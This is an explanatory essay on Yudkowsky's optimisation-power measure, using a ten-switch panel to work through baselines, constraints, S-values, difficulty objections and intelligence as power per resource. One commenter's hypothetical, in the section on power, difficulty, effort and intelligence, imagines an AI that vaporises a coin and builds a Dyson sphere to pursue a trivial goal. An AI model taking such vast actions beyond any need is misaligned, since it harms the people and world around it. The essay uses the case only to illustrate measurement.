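# Measuring optimisation power: separating an optimiser's pressure from the constraints placed upon it

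## Optimisation, constraints and bits: the background

Optimisation power measures how far a process steers events towards results that are high in some ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in 2008. A strong optimiser produces results that would be very improbable without it, and the measure expresses that improbability in bits, the unit of information theory.

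"Optimiser" is used broadly here. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, applied the idea to the designer of a Toyota Corolla, natural selection and the chess computer Deep Blue. It also covers a trained AI model that finds and repairs a fault in a program. These optimisers work in very different ways. An engineer can foresee how a part will behave, whereas natural selection has no foresight and only retains some chance mutations while others die out. But they are all predictable in a similar way. Someone who plays Deep Blue cannot tell which moves it will make or what the final position will look like, but can be fairly confident that Deep Blue will win. On a billiard table, by contrast, the only way to know where the balls will stop is normally to follow every collision. A system's goal-directedness is how well one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

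Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve it for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Planning algorithms qualify, as do the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters. The finished network may or may not qualify, depending on what computation it runs; an image classifier generally does not. Optimisation power concerns a system's results rather than its internal workings, so it needs the broader sense, in which one can ask how strongly a thing steers before knowing how it works. According to *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

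*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares the hope for a common scale of optimisation to what Claude Shannon did for information, which was a vague notion until his theory of communication gave it standard measures that apply across very different settings. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether building a wagon in 1850 took better or more optimisation than building a car in 1950, and it is hard to know what an answer would look like without a common scale. Measuring optimisation also has practical relevance for AI. Yudkowsky argued that a system that can steer the future only very weakly can do little harm or good, while one that can steer it strongly can do a great deal of either, whether or not anyone agrees to call it intelligent.

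### A panel with 1,024 settings

Suppose a panel has ten switches, each either on or off. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. These make up the outcome space, the set of possible results.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. On the panel, if the first switch matters more than all the others combined, the second more than all those after it, and so on, then all ten on is rank 1, all ten off is rank 1,024, and every other setting has its own rank in between. An ordering must meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists as completeness (any two options can be compared) and transitivity (if C is at least as good as B, and B as A, then C is at least as good as A). Some processes that look like optimisers don't meet them. In evolution, one variant of a gene can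 displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so none of the three is best.

The baseline distribution gives the probability each outcome would have if the optimiser were absent or inactive. If ten fair coin tosses decide the switches when nobody intervenes, every setting has a probability of 1/1,024. Real baselines are rarely so even, and somebody has to choose them, for example by asking what would happen if nobody acted or what would follow from some default action.

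Now someone sets the panel, and all ten switches end up on. A random setting would do as well once in 1,024 times. Turning on the first switch puts the result in the better half of the ranking, the top 512. The second switch halves that to 256, the third to 128, and after ten halvings only rank 1 is left. Each halving is one bit, so the result is worth 10 bits, or log₂ 1,024. Rank 32 is worth 5 bits, and rank 512 is worth only one. Shannon's information theory counts bits in the same way. In Warren Weaver's introduction to the theory, a free choice among 16 messages is worth 4 bits, because 16 is 2⁴.

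Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the bits from independent results add. The chance of finding two independent panels both at rank 1 is 1 in 1,048,576, which is worth 20 bits, ten for each panel. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) puts a one-in-a-million solution at 19.9 bits and explains the figure by the number of random tries such a solution would take. Drawing n options at random and keeping the one that scores highest, known as best-of-n, is itself a crude optimiser. On this panel, it takes 1,024 draws on average to get all ten on.

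The figure of 10 bits depends on the ranking and the baseline as well as the outcome. If the person at the panel had wanted all the switches off, the same setting would be the worst possible result and would count as 0 bits. It would also count as 0 bits if a timer turned on every switch each evening anyway, because the baseline probability of the result would be 1.

### Rankings and utilities

A ranking is enough to judge an outcome that has already happened, but often not one that is still uncertain. Bagiński (2024), in *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, imagines two agents. One achieves the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the third best with probability 0.5. The other achieves the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better.

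Which agent does better on average depends on how far apart the ranked outcomes are in value. Suppose the top four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0. The first agent then averages 5.5 and the second 8.91. If they are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, the first still averages 5.5 but the second drops to 1.98. Both sets of values fit the same ranking, but switching between them changes which agent has the higher average.

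A utility function represents the distances between outcomes by giving each outcome a number, so that one can compare gambles by their average utility. The numbers are usually found by asking which gambles someone prefers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until the traveller no longer minds which. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales describe the same choices, because adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change which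 gambles are preferred. One can therefore say that the gap between two outcomes is twice as wide as another gap, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

An optimiser usually makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, rather than guaranteeing a single outcome. Information theory has three standard quantities for describing such changes.

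Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, in bits: H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over all outcomes x. When coin tosses set all ten switches on the panel, the entropy is 10 bits. If somebody turns the first seven switches on and leaves the last three to the coins, eight settings remain equally likely and the entropy is 3 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, p, departs from another, q: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information*, a set of notes on information theory, describes it as the inefficiency of assuming q when the true distribution is p. If p is the distribution for the panel with seven switches fixed and q is the baseline, the probability of each of the eight remaining settings rises from 1/1,024 to 1/8, a factor of 128, so the divergence is 7 bits. Swapping p and q makes the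 divergence infinite, because the baseline gives some probability to settings that can no longer occur.

KL divergence does not depend on which outcomes are good. Someone who turned the first seven switches off would also produce a divergence of 7 bits from the baseline, but the outcome would be among the worst eight in the ranking, where optimisation power is at most about 0.01 bits. A large divergence shows that something has changed the odds, but the ranking is also needed to judge whether the change is an achievement.

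Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing another. A gauge that always shows the first switch's position correctly gives 1 bit about that switch, while a faulty gauge that is right three times in four, whichever position the switch is in, gives only 0.19 bits.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an optimiser as an operation that takes an amount of optimising power k, a target value function and an initial distribution, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution does not change. As k grows, the average value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies where the target is close to its highest value. The paper focuses on the case where the target is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

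One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each outcome by e to the power of k times its value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the all-on setting has a value of 1 and every other setting has a value of 0, the probability of all-on is 1/1,024 at k = 0, about 52 per cent at k = 7 and about 96 per cent at k = 10. Here k is a parameter of the optimiser, not a number of bits. For the Boltzmann optimiser, it depends on the units of value, because doubling every value has the same effect as doubling k. At least on paper, the definition does separate the optimiser's strength from the set of outcomes it works on.

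### Four kinds of constraint

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) describes an optimisation problem in computer science as an objective function to maximise or minimise and a feasible region to search. For instance, a program can compute the square root of two by searching for the number x that minimises (x² − 2)². If it can search all the positive numbers, it approaches 1.41421, but if it is confined to numbers between 0 and 1, the best it can find is 1. The constraint makes the answer worse even though the program is just as good at searching.

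Outside mathematics, nobody specifies the feasible region in advance, and many things can shrink it. From here on, a constraint is anything that limits which outcomes an optimiser can reach. The panel shows four kinds. In each case below, the optimiser gets the first seven switches right, and chance decides the last three.

**What the world makes possible.** The last three switches flicker at random, whatever anyone does to them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ranked games by how much difference intelligence makes, from none in fair roulette to a little in blackjack and a lot in chess and Go. The same commenter asked what happens to the calculation when some of the desirable outcomes are impossible.

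An optimiser's resources can limit what it achieves. For example, setting a switch might cost a dollar when the optimiser has only seven dollars. Another of Yudkowsky's readers said they might manage to build a motor vehicle with tools, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island, with the same abilities, they would probably get no further than a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle.

An optimiser may be limited in what it can observe and do. Its arm may reach only the first seven of the ten switches. Or it may reach all ten but be unable to see how the last three coins fell, so flipping those switches leaves the odds at one half. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of what an agent can do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting state. An agent whose actions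 change nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and one whose arm reaches seven switches has seven. Empowerment measures the options open to an agent, regardless of how well the agent uses them.

**Rules that others impose** can also limit an optimiser. For example, the owner of the panel has forbidden the optimiser to touch the last three switches. It could still physically reach the better settings, so the limit holds only while the optimiser complies or somebody enforces the rule. The other three kinds of limit do not depend on compliance.

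The boundaries between these are not always sharp. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarked that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The difficulty could be attributed to the world or to a shortage of supplies. Similarly, a human chess player could break the rules by moving a bishop like a rook, but for a program that can output only legal moves, the rules are a limit on what it can do.

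In all these cases the panel ends up somewhere in the top eight places, each equally likely. An optimiser with no constraints that had worked out the first seven switches and was guessing at the rest would produce the same distribution of results. Good results are also ambiguous, since a single button marked "all on" would let almost anyone reach rank 1. The problem is therefore to determine how much of a good or poor result is due to the optimiser and how much to its constraints.

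The usual vocabulary can blur the distinction between an optimiser's pressure and the constraints on it. "Optimisation pressure" loosely means how strongly a process selects among the options open to it, which sounds like a property of the optimiser alone. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) interprets a parameter, λ, as optimisation pressure, and interprets the resulting behaviour as what the agent would otherwise do, softly constrained to stay close to a uniform random choice. A change in λ can therefore be described as a change in either the pressure or the constraint.

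## Yudkowsky's measure: how improbable is a result this good?

Yudkowsky set out the measure in two posts, *Optimization* on 13 September 2008 and *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of weighting them, which mathematicians call a measure on the outcome space. For a finite set of equally likely outcomes, this just means counting them.

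The calculation starts from the outcome the optimiser achieved. It takes the combined weight of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the achieved one, and divides it by the weight of the whole outcome space. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction, so a fraction of 1/1,000 gives log₂ 1,000.

Suppose someone leaves the first eight switches of the panel on and the last two off. Only three settings are better, so this one is rank 4. Four of the 1,024 settings are therefore at least this good, a share of 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the result measures 8 bits.

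When the weights are baseline probabilities, they add up to 1, so the formula is OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), where the sum runs over every outcome y at least as good as x. The sum is the probability of doing at least this well by default. If loaded coins set each switch to "on" three times in four, the chance of rank 4 or better rises from 1/256 to about 1/10, and the same setting has an OP of only 3.3 bits. Choosing the baseline is itself hard.

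The sum has to cover every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, because an outcome's own probability doesn't measure how good it is. With fair coins, each exact setting of the panel has a probability of 1/1,024, so the worst setting is as improbable as the best. The sum also includes ties, which lower the score. *draft introduction to optimization* gives the example of three coin flips, ranked by the number of heads. Three heads is one result in eight, or 3 bits. Two heads can happen in three ways, which together with three heads make up half of the eight results, so two heads scores only 1 bit.

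Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Someone who tried one random arrangement of those atoms in every Planck interval, an extremely short unit of time, would need many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon. Even in a working car, most ways of rearranging the air conditioner's parts would leave the car without air conditioning. The Corolla is highly optimised because so few arrangements are as good, though it is not optimal, since faster, safer and more efficient cars are possible.

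In Yudkowsky's phrase, an optimiser with 20 bits of power "can hit a target that's one in a million". Logarithms keep the figures manageable, as most optimisers achieve results far less likely than that. One in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and typing a particular ten-letter word at random is about 47. Producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering the letters in a book would take vastly more than a trillion attempts.

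Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a car or a play. Yudkowsky accepted that, and compared the measure to exact Bayesian updating, an ideal that practical methods can only approximate. He also distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he would measure by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and from difficulty, which the AI researcher Shane Legg raised in an objection.

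### Surprise if there were no optimiser

Yudkowsky interpreted the number as how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was at work. He argued that this "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's measure repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. This tail area includes results that didn't happen. Bayesian updating instead uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. So you also need to know what an optimiser would probably have done.

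The commenter imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 times. For example, on a panel of 120 switches, ranked like the smaller one, a setting with the first ten on and the rest off is worth exactly 10 bits. An optimiser that always achieves at least 100 bits would have turned on the first hundred switches, so it can't have produced this setting. Even if the optimiser breaks down once in a million times and leaves every switch to the coins, the result still favours chance by a million to one.

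The evidence can also be stronger than the score. Suppose we know that a machine always stops at rank 4 on the ordinary panel. Finding the panel at rank 4 then favours the machine over the coins by 1,024 to 1, which is 10 bits of evidence from a result that scores 8 bits.

The commenter allowed that the reasoning might work if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose the person at the panel is equally likely to get anywhere from none to all ten of the switches right before the first mistake, and coin flips decide the rest. Rank 4 then has a probability of 1/22, against 1/1,024 under chance alone. The ratio is about 47 to 1, or 5.5 bits. Each further correct switch doubles the ratio, except the last, so the evidence rises with the score but stays roughly 2.5 bits below it. The objection is right that the score alone doesn't determine how much to update, but the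 score still measures how high in the ranking a result lies.

If "extreme" means "good", optimisation power is exactly the negative logarithm of the p-value for the hypothesis that there was no optimiser. Some statisticians recommend reporting that logarithm in ordinary research. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, call it the S-value and compare it to a run of heads from a fair coin. The conventional significance threshold of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. Huber (2025), in *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values*, uses the same comparison for clinical trials.

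Rafi and Greenland treat the S-value only as information against a hypothesis and its background assumptions, not as support for a rival hypothesis. As *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) puts it, a high S-value indicates that an outcome is rare under the assumed model. Eight bits on the panel count against fair coins, but the explanation could be loaded coins rather than a person. Rafi and Greenland therefore advise testing the alternatives too. They reanalysed a study whose authors had declared no association between antidepressant use in pregnancy and autism in the child. The data carried 4.31 bits against no association but only 1.42 bits against a doubling of the rate, so a doubling fitted the data better.

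A question that audiences often asked Yudkowsky shows how much these alternatives can matter. They asked whether he was repeating the creationist argument that a working rabbit is astonishingly unlikely to fall out of a shaken box of atoms. He agreed that this is improbable, but the improbability is evidence only against random shaking, not against natural selection.

*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that the Bayesian reading describes how one would infer anything, applied to a vague notion of an optimisation process, and that it can't be used to identify the pace of AI development. This seems a fair criticism of the inference, but the score itself needs only a ranking and a baseline. Anyone comparing two AI systems would have to use the same ranking and baseline for both.

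A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had a different worry. The better you understand an optimiser, the less its results surprise you, so understanding it would seem to make it less of an optimiser. Another commenter replied that the relevant surprise is what you would feel if you believed there was no optimiser. Learning how the optimiser works doesn't change that surprise. The first commenter still thought it odd for the measure to depend on anyone's beliefs.

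### The switch that saves the world

Yudkowsky also described the measure in terms of entropy. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know which way it is set, so it has one bit of entropy. You can force the switch to "saved", but by the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so you have to put a bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance by radiating a photon of waste heat. You care about the switch but not the photon, so the entropy of the things you care about has gone down, although the entropy of the universe has not.

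Forcing the switch to "destroyed" would remove the same bit of uncertainty but count as 0 bits of optimisation power, which is why Yudkowsky speaks of negentropy, or entropy removed, relative to a preference ordering. One commenter couldn't at first see how the formula amounted to negentropy. *draft introduction to optimization* connects the two by grouping all the outcomes "at least as good as x". The panel's 1,024 equally likely settings have an entropy of 10 bits, and the top four have an entropy of 2 bits. The difference, 8 bits, is the optimisation power of a result ranked fourth.

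The link also holds for non-uniform baselines, with KL divergence in place of the difference in entropy. Restricting the baseline to outcomes at least as good as x and rescaling it to sum to 1 gives a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original baseline equals the optimisation power of x.

Optimisation produces waste heat, which has to go somewhere that doesn't matter. Yudkowsky argued that if people cared about everything equally, down to the path of each photon, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible. A commenter asked whether some other mind might watch you save the world and see a photon maximiser that had hit a switch by accident. Under that mind's ranking, all the bits of optimisation would come from the photon's path, and hitting the switch would add none.

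### Working out what an optimiser wants

So far we have taken the ranking as given, but an observer often has to infer it. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string. How do you know that a mind didn't want exactly that string?

Yudkowsky's answer draws on Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor in which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest message, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Sending the 30 flips takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted that string doesn't shorten the message, because specifying the string as the mind's goal also takes 30 bits.

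It can save many bits when the same goal explains many results. Suppose somebody sets the panel every evening and always chooses one of the four highest-ranked settings, each equally often. Listing the settings takes 10 bits an evening. Once the ranking is known, identifying which of the four was chosen takes only 2 bits. This saves 8 bits an evening, which equals the lowest optimisation power the person ever achieves. If describing the ranking and the person's strength takes 40 bits, the total saving equals that after five evenings, and every later evening adds a net saving of 8 bits.

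The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that without a narrow enough range of possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimisation, because you could declare whatever path a system followed to be the preferred one. Yudkowsky replied that preferences are usually stable for longer than the intervals between observations, and that similar things, such as different humans, often want similar things. Preferences inferred from early observations should therefore predict later observations. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes this as a kind of bookkeeping. Some of the evidence is used to establish that there is an optimiser, some to infer its goal and some to estimate its power, and these inferences must then predict the remaining observations well enough to make up for the evidence used.

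Even then, an explanation without a goal may be better. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" predicts its behaviour just as well as "it wants to land heads". The same applies to the panel, where "the first eight switches are always on" is shorter than any account of someone's preferences.

Attributing a goal to a system becomes useful when you can disturb the system so that its next steps are hard to predict but the final result is still predictable, as with Deep Blue's games against different opponents. This usefulness depends on the observer as well as the system. Yudkowsky noted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need goals to predict a human, because it could model the brain as a mechanism.

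You can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents at high temperatures. The cables would move electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens used it for.

### Adding bits across problems

Bits from independent problems add because −log₂(pq) = −log₂ p − log₂ q, where p and q are the chances of doing at least this well on each problem. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* notes that negative logarithms are the only non-negative functions that give less likely events higher values and add across independent events. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.

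Two panels that both end up at rank 4 therefore score 16 bits together, if "at least as good" means at least as good on each panel. But that definition doesn't rank every pair of results. For example, it doesn't rank a pair with rank 1 on one panel and rank 16 on the other against two rank 4s. If you rank pairs by the total of their separate scores, those two pairs are equal, and 50 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs are at least as good as two rank 4s. The combined result then scores only 14.4 bits.

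Statisticians met the same difficulty with S-values. In *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, Greenland and Rafi (2020) corrected earlier drafts of their work that had called S-values additive across independent studies. The values add up to a summary statistic, but the combined information against the hypothesis is less than their sum, because the same total can come from several moderately surprising results or one very surprising result.

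Additivity also means that a machine can raise its total score by repeating a task, without becoming any stronger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of which is best. It scores 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice. The commenter suggested calling the total the "optimization pressure exerted" and measuring the machine's power by the average it would score over everything it might do. If a second machine scores 2, 2 and 3 bits in three runs, its observed average is 2.33, but it may have been unlucky. Its true average depends on how often it would find the best state in the long run. The formal version of the measure in *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) is also an average of this kind.

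### What a random draw scores

One might expect a process that does no optimising to average zero bits. It doesn't.

Imagine a continuous range of outcomes with no ties, and draw one at random from the baseline. Let u be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as that draw. Since the draw is random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score is −log₂ u, which is at least s whenever u is at most 2⁻ˢ, so the probability of scoring at least s is 2⁻ˢ. The average of a quantity that is never negative is the area under this curve:

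∫₀^∞ 2⁻ˢ ds = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

With natural logarithms, the average is exactly 1 nat. Greenland and Rafi give the same average for S-values when the tested model is true.

Half of all random draws score more than 1 bit. The average is higher, at about 1.44 bits, because a few draws score very well, including one in 1,024 that reaches 10 bits or more. The average is lower in a finite outcome space. It is still about 1.44 bits for the ten-switch panel, but only 0.5 for a single switch, which scores either 1 bit or 0.

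The average score is zero only if the worst outcome is certain, as mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out. Even an optimiser that changes nothing gets a positive score, and these scores build up over many problems. A hundred random draws from continuous spaces total about 144 bits on average, which could easily be mistaken for an achievement.

The statistician I. J. Good dealt with the corresponding problem by subtracting 1 nat from each surprisal. Random draws then average zero, but any surprisal below 1 nat becomes negative. Greenland and Rafi objected to those negative values and left the scores unadjusted.

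In *draft introduction to optimization*, the preferred measure is the difference between two states' scores. Moving the panel from rank 32 to rank 4 raises its score from 5 bits to 8, so the move is worth 3 bits. Moving it back is worth −3, and doing nothing is worth 0. If coin flips set the panel both before and after, the average difference is zero, as it should be. But someone who keeps the panel at rank 1 while other people try to disturb it also gets 0, unless the final state is compared with what would have happened without that person.

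### From outcomes to plans

A person who sets the panel by tossing ten coins may get all ten switches on. That outcome scores 10 bits, though the plan was no better than chance. Yudkowsky suggested that one could score the plan instead. A plan's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes. After putting a weighting on the space of plans, one finds the weighted share with an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's, and converts that share into bits as before.

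A preference ordering of outcomes is no longer enough to score plans, because a plan usually leads to a gamble. If the two agents' gambles from the previous section are the only two plans and have equal weight, the plan with the higher average utility scores 1 bit and the other scores 0. Changing the utilities of the outcomes can therefore swap the scores, even if the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Other proposals for bringing utilities into the measure have their own difficulties.

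The same approach works for devices. Few people value a Corolla for its own sake, but one can still ask how many other designs would be at least as useful for getting around.

An observer also has to supply the probabilities. If the optimiser understands the world better than the observer does, a brilliant plan may look mediocre and get too low a score. Yudkowsky suggested that the observer could detect this because the optimiser would keep doing better, on average, than the observer's probabilities predict.

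The choice of plans to include matters just as much. Suppose the panel has a single button that turns everything on, and the only options are to press it or let the coins set the switches. Pressing it scores 10 bits when measured by outcome but only 1 bit when measured by plan, since it is the better of two equally weighted options. Counting only the plans open to an optimiser therefore removes some of the credit that comes from its circumstances, but somebody has to decide which plans were open.

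## Power, difficulty, effort and intelligence

Someone who presses a button marked "all on" and someone who finds the same setting after hours of trial and error both score 10 bits when measured by outcome. Yudkowsky's measure records only how improbable the result was, not how hard the problem was, how much work the search did, or how efficiently the optimiser used its time, computing power and materials. "Power" can suggest any of these four quantities, and much of the early argument about the measure came from confusing them.

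An optimiser can put in enormous effort while exerting little optimisation power. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power a search of the universe for any sign that the coin survived. Despite all this work, the result counts as only about 1 bit of optimisation, because a fair coin fails to land heads half the time anyway.

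### Tiny targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who had worked on defining machine intelligence, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that the size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards it. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its slopes lead the wrong way.

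Two new versions of the panel show what Legg meant. In each, the owner secretly picks one setting at random as the target. One panel has 100 switches and a gauge that shows how many are right. You can flip each switch in turn and keep the change if the gauge rises, so you need to test at most 100 flips to earn 100 bits. The other panel has only 40 switches, and its gauge is replaced by a lamp that lights when all 40 are right. Hitting that target earns 40 bits and takes about 550 billion tries on average. The order of the tries makes no difference, because a dark lamp rules out only the setting you have just tried.

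Phil Goetz gave a mathematical example that amounts to minimising the length of a vector, which is a list of n numbers giving the position of a point. The length is the point's distance from zero. Widening the range of the numbers or adding more of them enlarges the space without making the problem harder, but the score grows without limit. If the baseline picks a point at random within a distance R of zero, the chance of landing within a smaller distance r is (r/R)ⁿ, so getting that close is worth n log₂(R/r) bits. When R is 1,024 times r, that comes to 10 bits per dimension, or 10,000 bits in a thousand dimensions. A program can get that close from any starting point within R by halving every number ten times.

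Other readers found similar cases. One considered searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Searching all programs under ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those under one gigabyte, but if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer. A commenter named Toby considered strings of ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Producing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because many more strings qualify.

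A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks that can have the same score. One is to find the number y that makes x + y equal to z, which takes a single subtraction. The other is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true, and no known method does that efficiently for every formula. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, a desk calculator scores the same as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computing.

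### Deep Blue and its programmers

Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is judging it. The Newton–Raphson method, which solves equations by following their slopes, was once a brilliant innovation and is now routine. A programmer vastly better than any human might find writing Deep Blue as easy as listing the Fibonacci numbers, but Deep Blue would play chess just as well.

People also tend to credit the wrong optimiser. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, had to work at every game, but so did Deep Blue. Yudkowsky therefore compared Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with natural selection, perhaps together with the economy that built their hardware. Breathing similarly feels effortless, but part of the brainstem regulates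 it all the time.

When another reader raised the point about smooth and rugged landscapes again, Yudkowsky responded with the example of checkers, for which researchers had recently written a provably perfect player. If a problem needs no optimisation once somebody has a program that solves it, then playing perfect checkers needs none. Yudkowsky thought that conclusion was absurd. He called the program the most powerful possible optimiser for checkers, though perhaps not the most efficient.

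He did suggest a way to bring difficulty into the score. Someone who has lost their keys looks first in the places that are most likely or easiest to check. Outcomes could be weighted in the same way, so that "obvious" solutions are already probable and score few bits. On the panel with the gauge, a weighting based on the switch-by-switch method would put nearly all the probability on the target, and the 100 bits would shrink to almost nothing. But as Yudkowsky noted, this brings the observer's intelligence into the problem. Legg gave a similar answer to a reader who hoped to convert hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Listing every point in order of desirability makes the best one trivial to find, but making the list requires solving the problem first.

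The rest of the reply did not persuade Legg either. Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to "quantify the power of a mind", so a very high score should indicate a powerful mind. Yet on problems like Goetz's, a very simple algorithm on modest hardware gets a very high score. Legg thought only a strong believer in the No Free Lunch theorems could deny this. According to these theorems, no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. If real problems were a random sample of all possible ones, nearly all of them would be as unhelpful as the panel with the lamp, and the size of the target would be a fair guide to difficulty.

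Real problems usually have more structure than that. *Counting Arguments and AI*, a personal blog post, gives the example of a green opsin, a light-sensitive protein in the eye, which is very unlikely to arise from scratch but fairly easy to reach by modifying a red one. The difficulty depends on whether small changes can lead to improvement, however many possibilities there are.

Legg seems to be right that a score on a single problem can't show how capable an optimiser is. Yudkowsky is right that one can measure a result without knowing how hard it was to achieve, but he overstates how far difficulty depends on the observer. The lamp panel takes 550 billion tries on average for any searcher without inside information, however intelligent. Difficulty depends on what the searcher can find out during the search, and it needs its own measure, such as the number of tries or computing steps that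 the best available method requires.

### Averaging over many problems

One remedy is to test an optimiser on many problems. A commenter named David compared a program that climbs whatever hill it starts on with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. If there is only one hill, both reach the top and score the same. The second program scores higher on average across a class of landscapes, because the first often gets stuck on a lower peak.

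Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already defined intelligence as a weighted total of an agent's performance across environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives the intelligence of an agent π as I(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is how well the agent performs in an environment, for instance its total reward. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments count for more: one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits about one in a million. A program that can only shrink vectors does well in few of these environments, and its 10,000 bits of improbability don't raise its score, which depends on reward. The rewards come from the environment, whereas optimisation power uses the optimiser's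 own preferences. The formula also leaves out how much computation the agent needs, and it is uncomputable.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky kept optimisation power as a measure of results and defined intelligence separately, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means the optimiser can pursue its goals through many parts of the world, including unfamiliar ones. For example, people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing as the candle makers of the past, but they get it in a way no candle maker would have suspected.

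Yudkowsky proposed measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post in a series revisiting his essays, summarises the idea and gives an alternative divisor, the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought that this counted resources towards intelligence when they should count against it. It would also overrate natural selection, which took billions of years and a whole planet to build the butterfly. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argued that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far surpass biology.

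Tim Tyler, another commenter, pointed out that if you ignore time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. On the panel with the gauge, exhaustive search scores the same 100 bits as the switch-by-switch method but takes around 6 × 10²⁹ tries on average. Dividing the bits by the number of tries gives the switch-by-switch method at least one bit per try and exhaustive search almost nothing, as it should.

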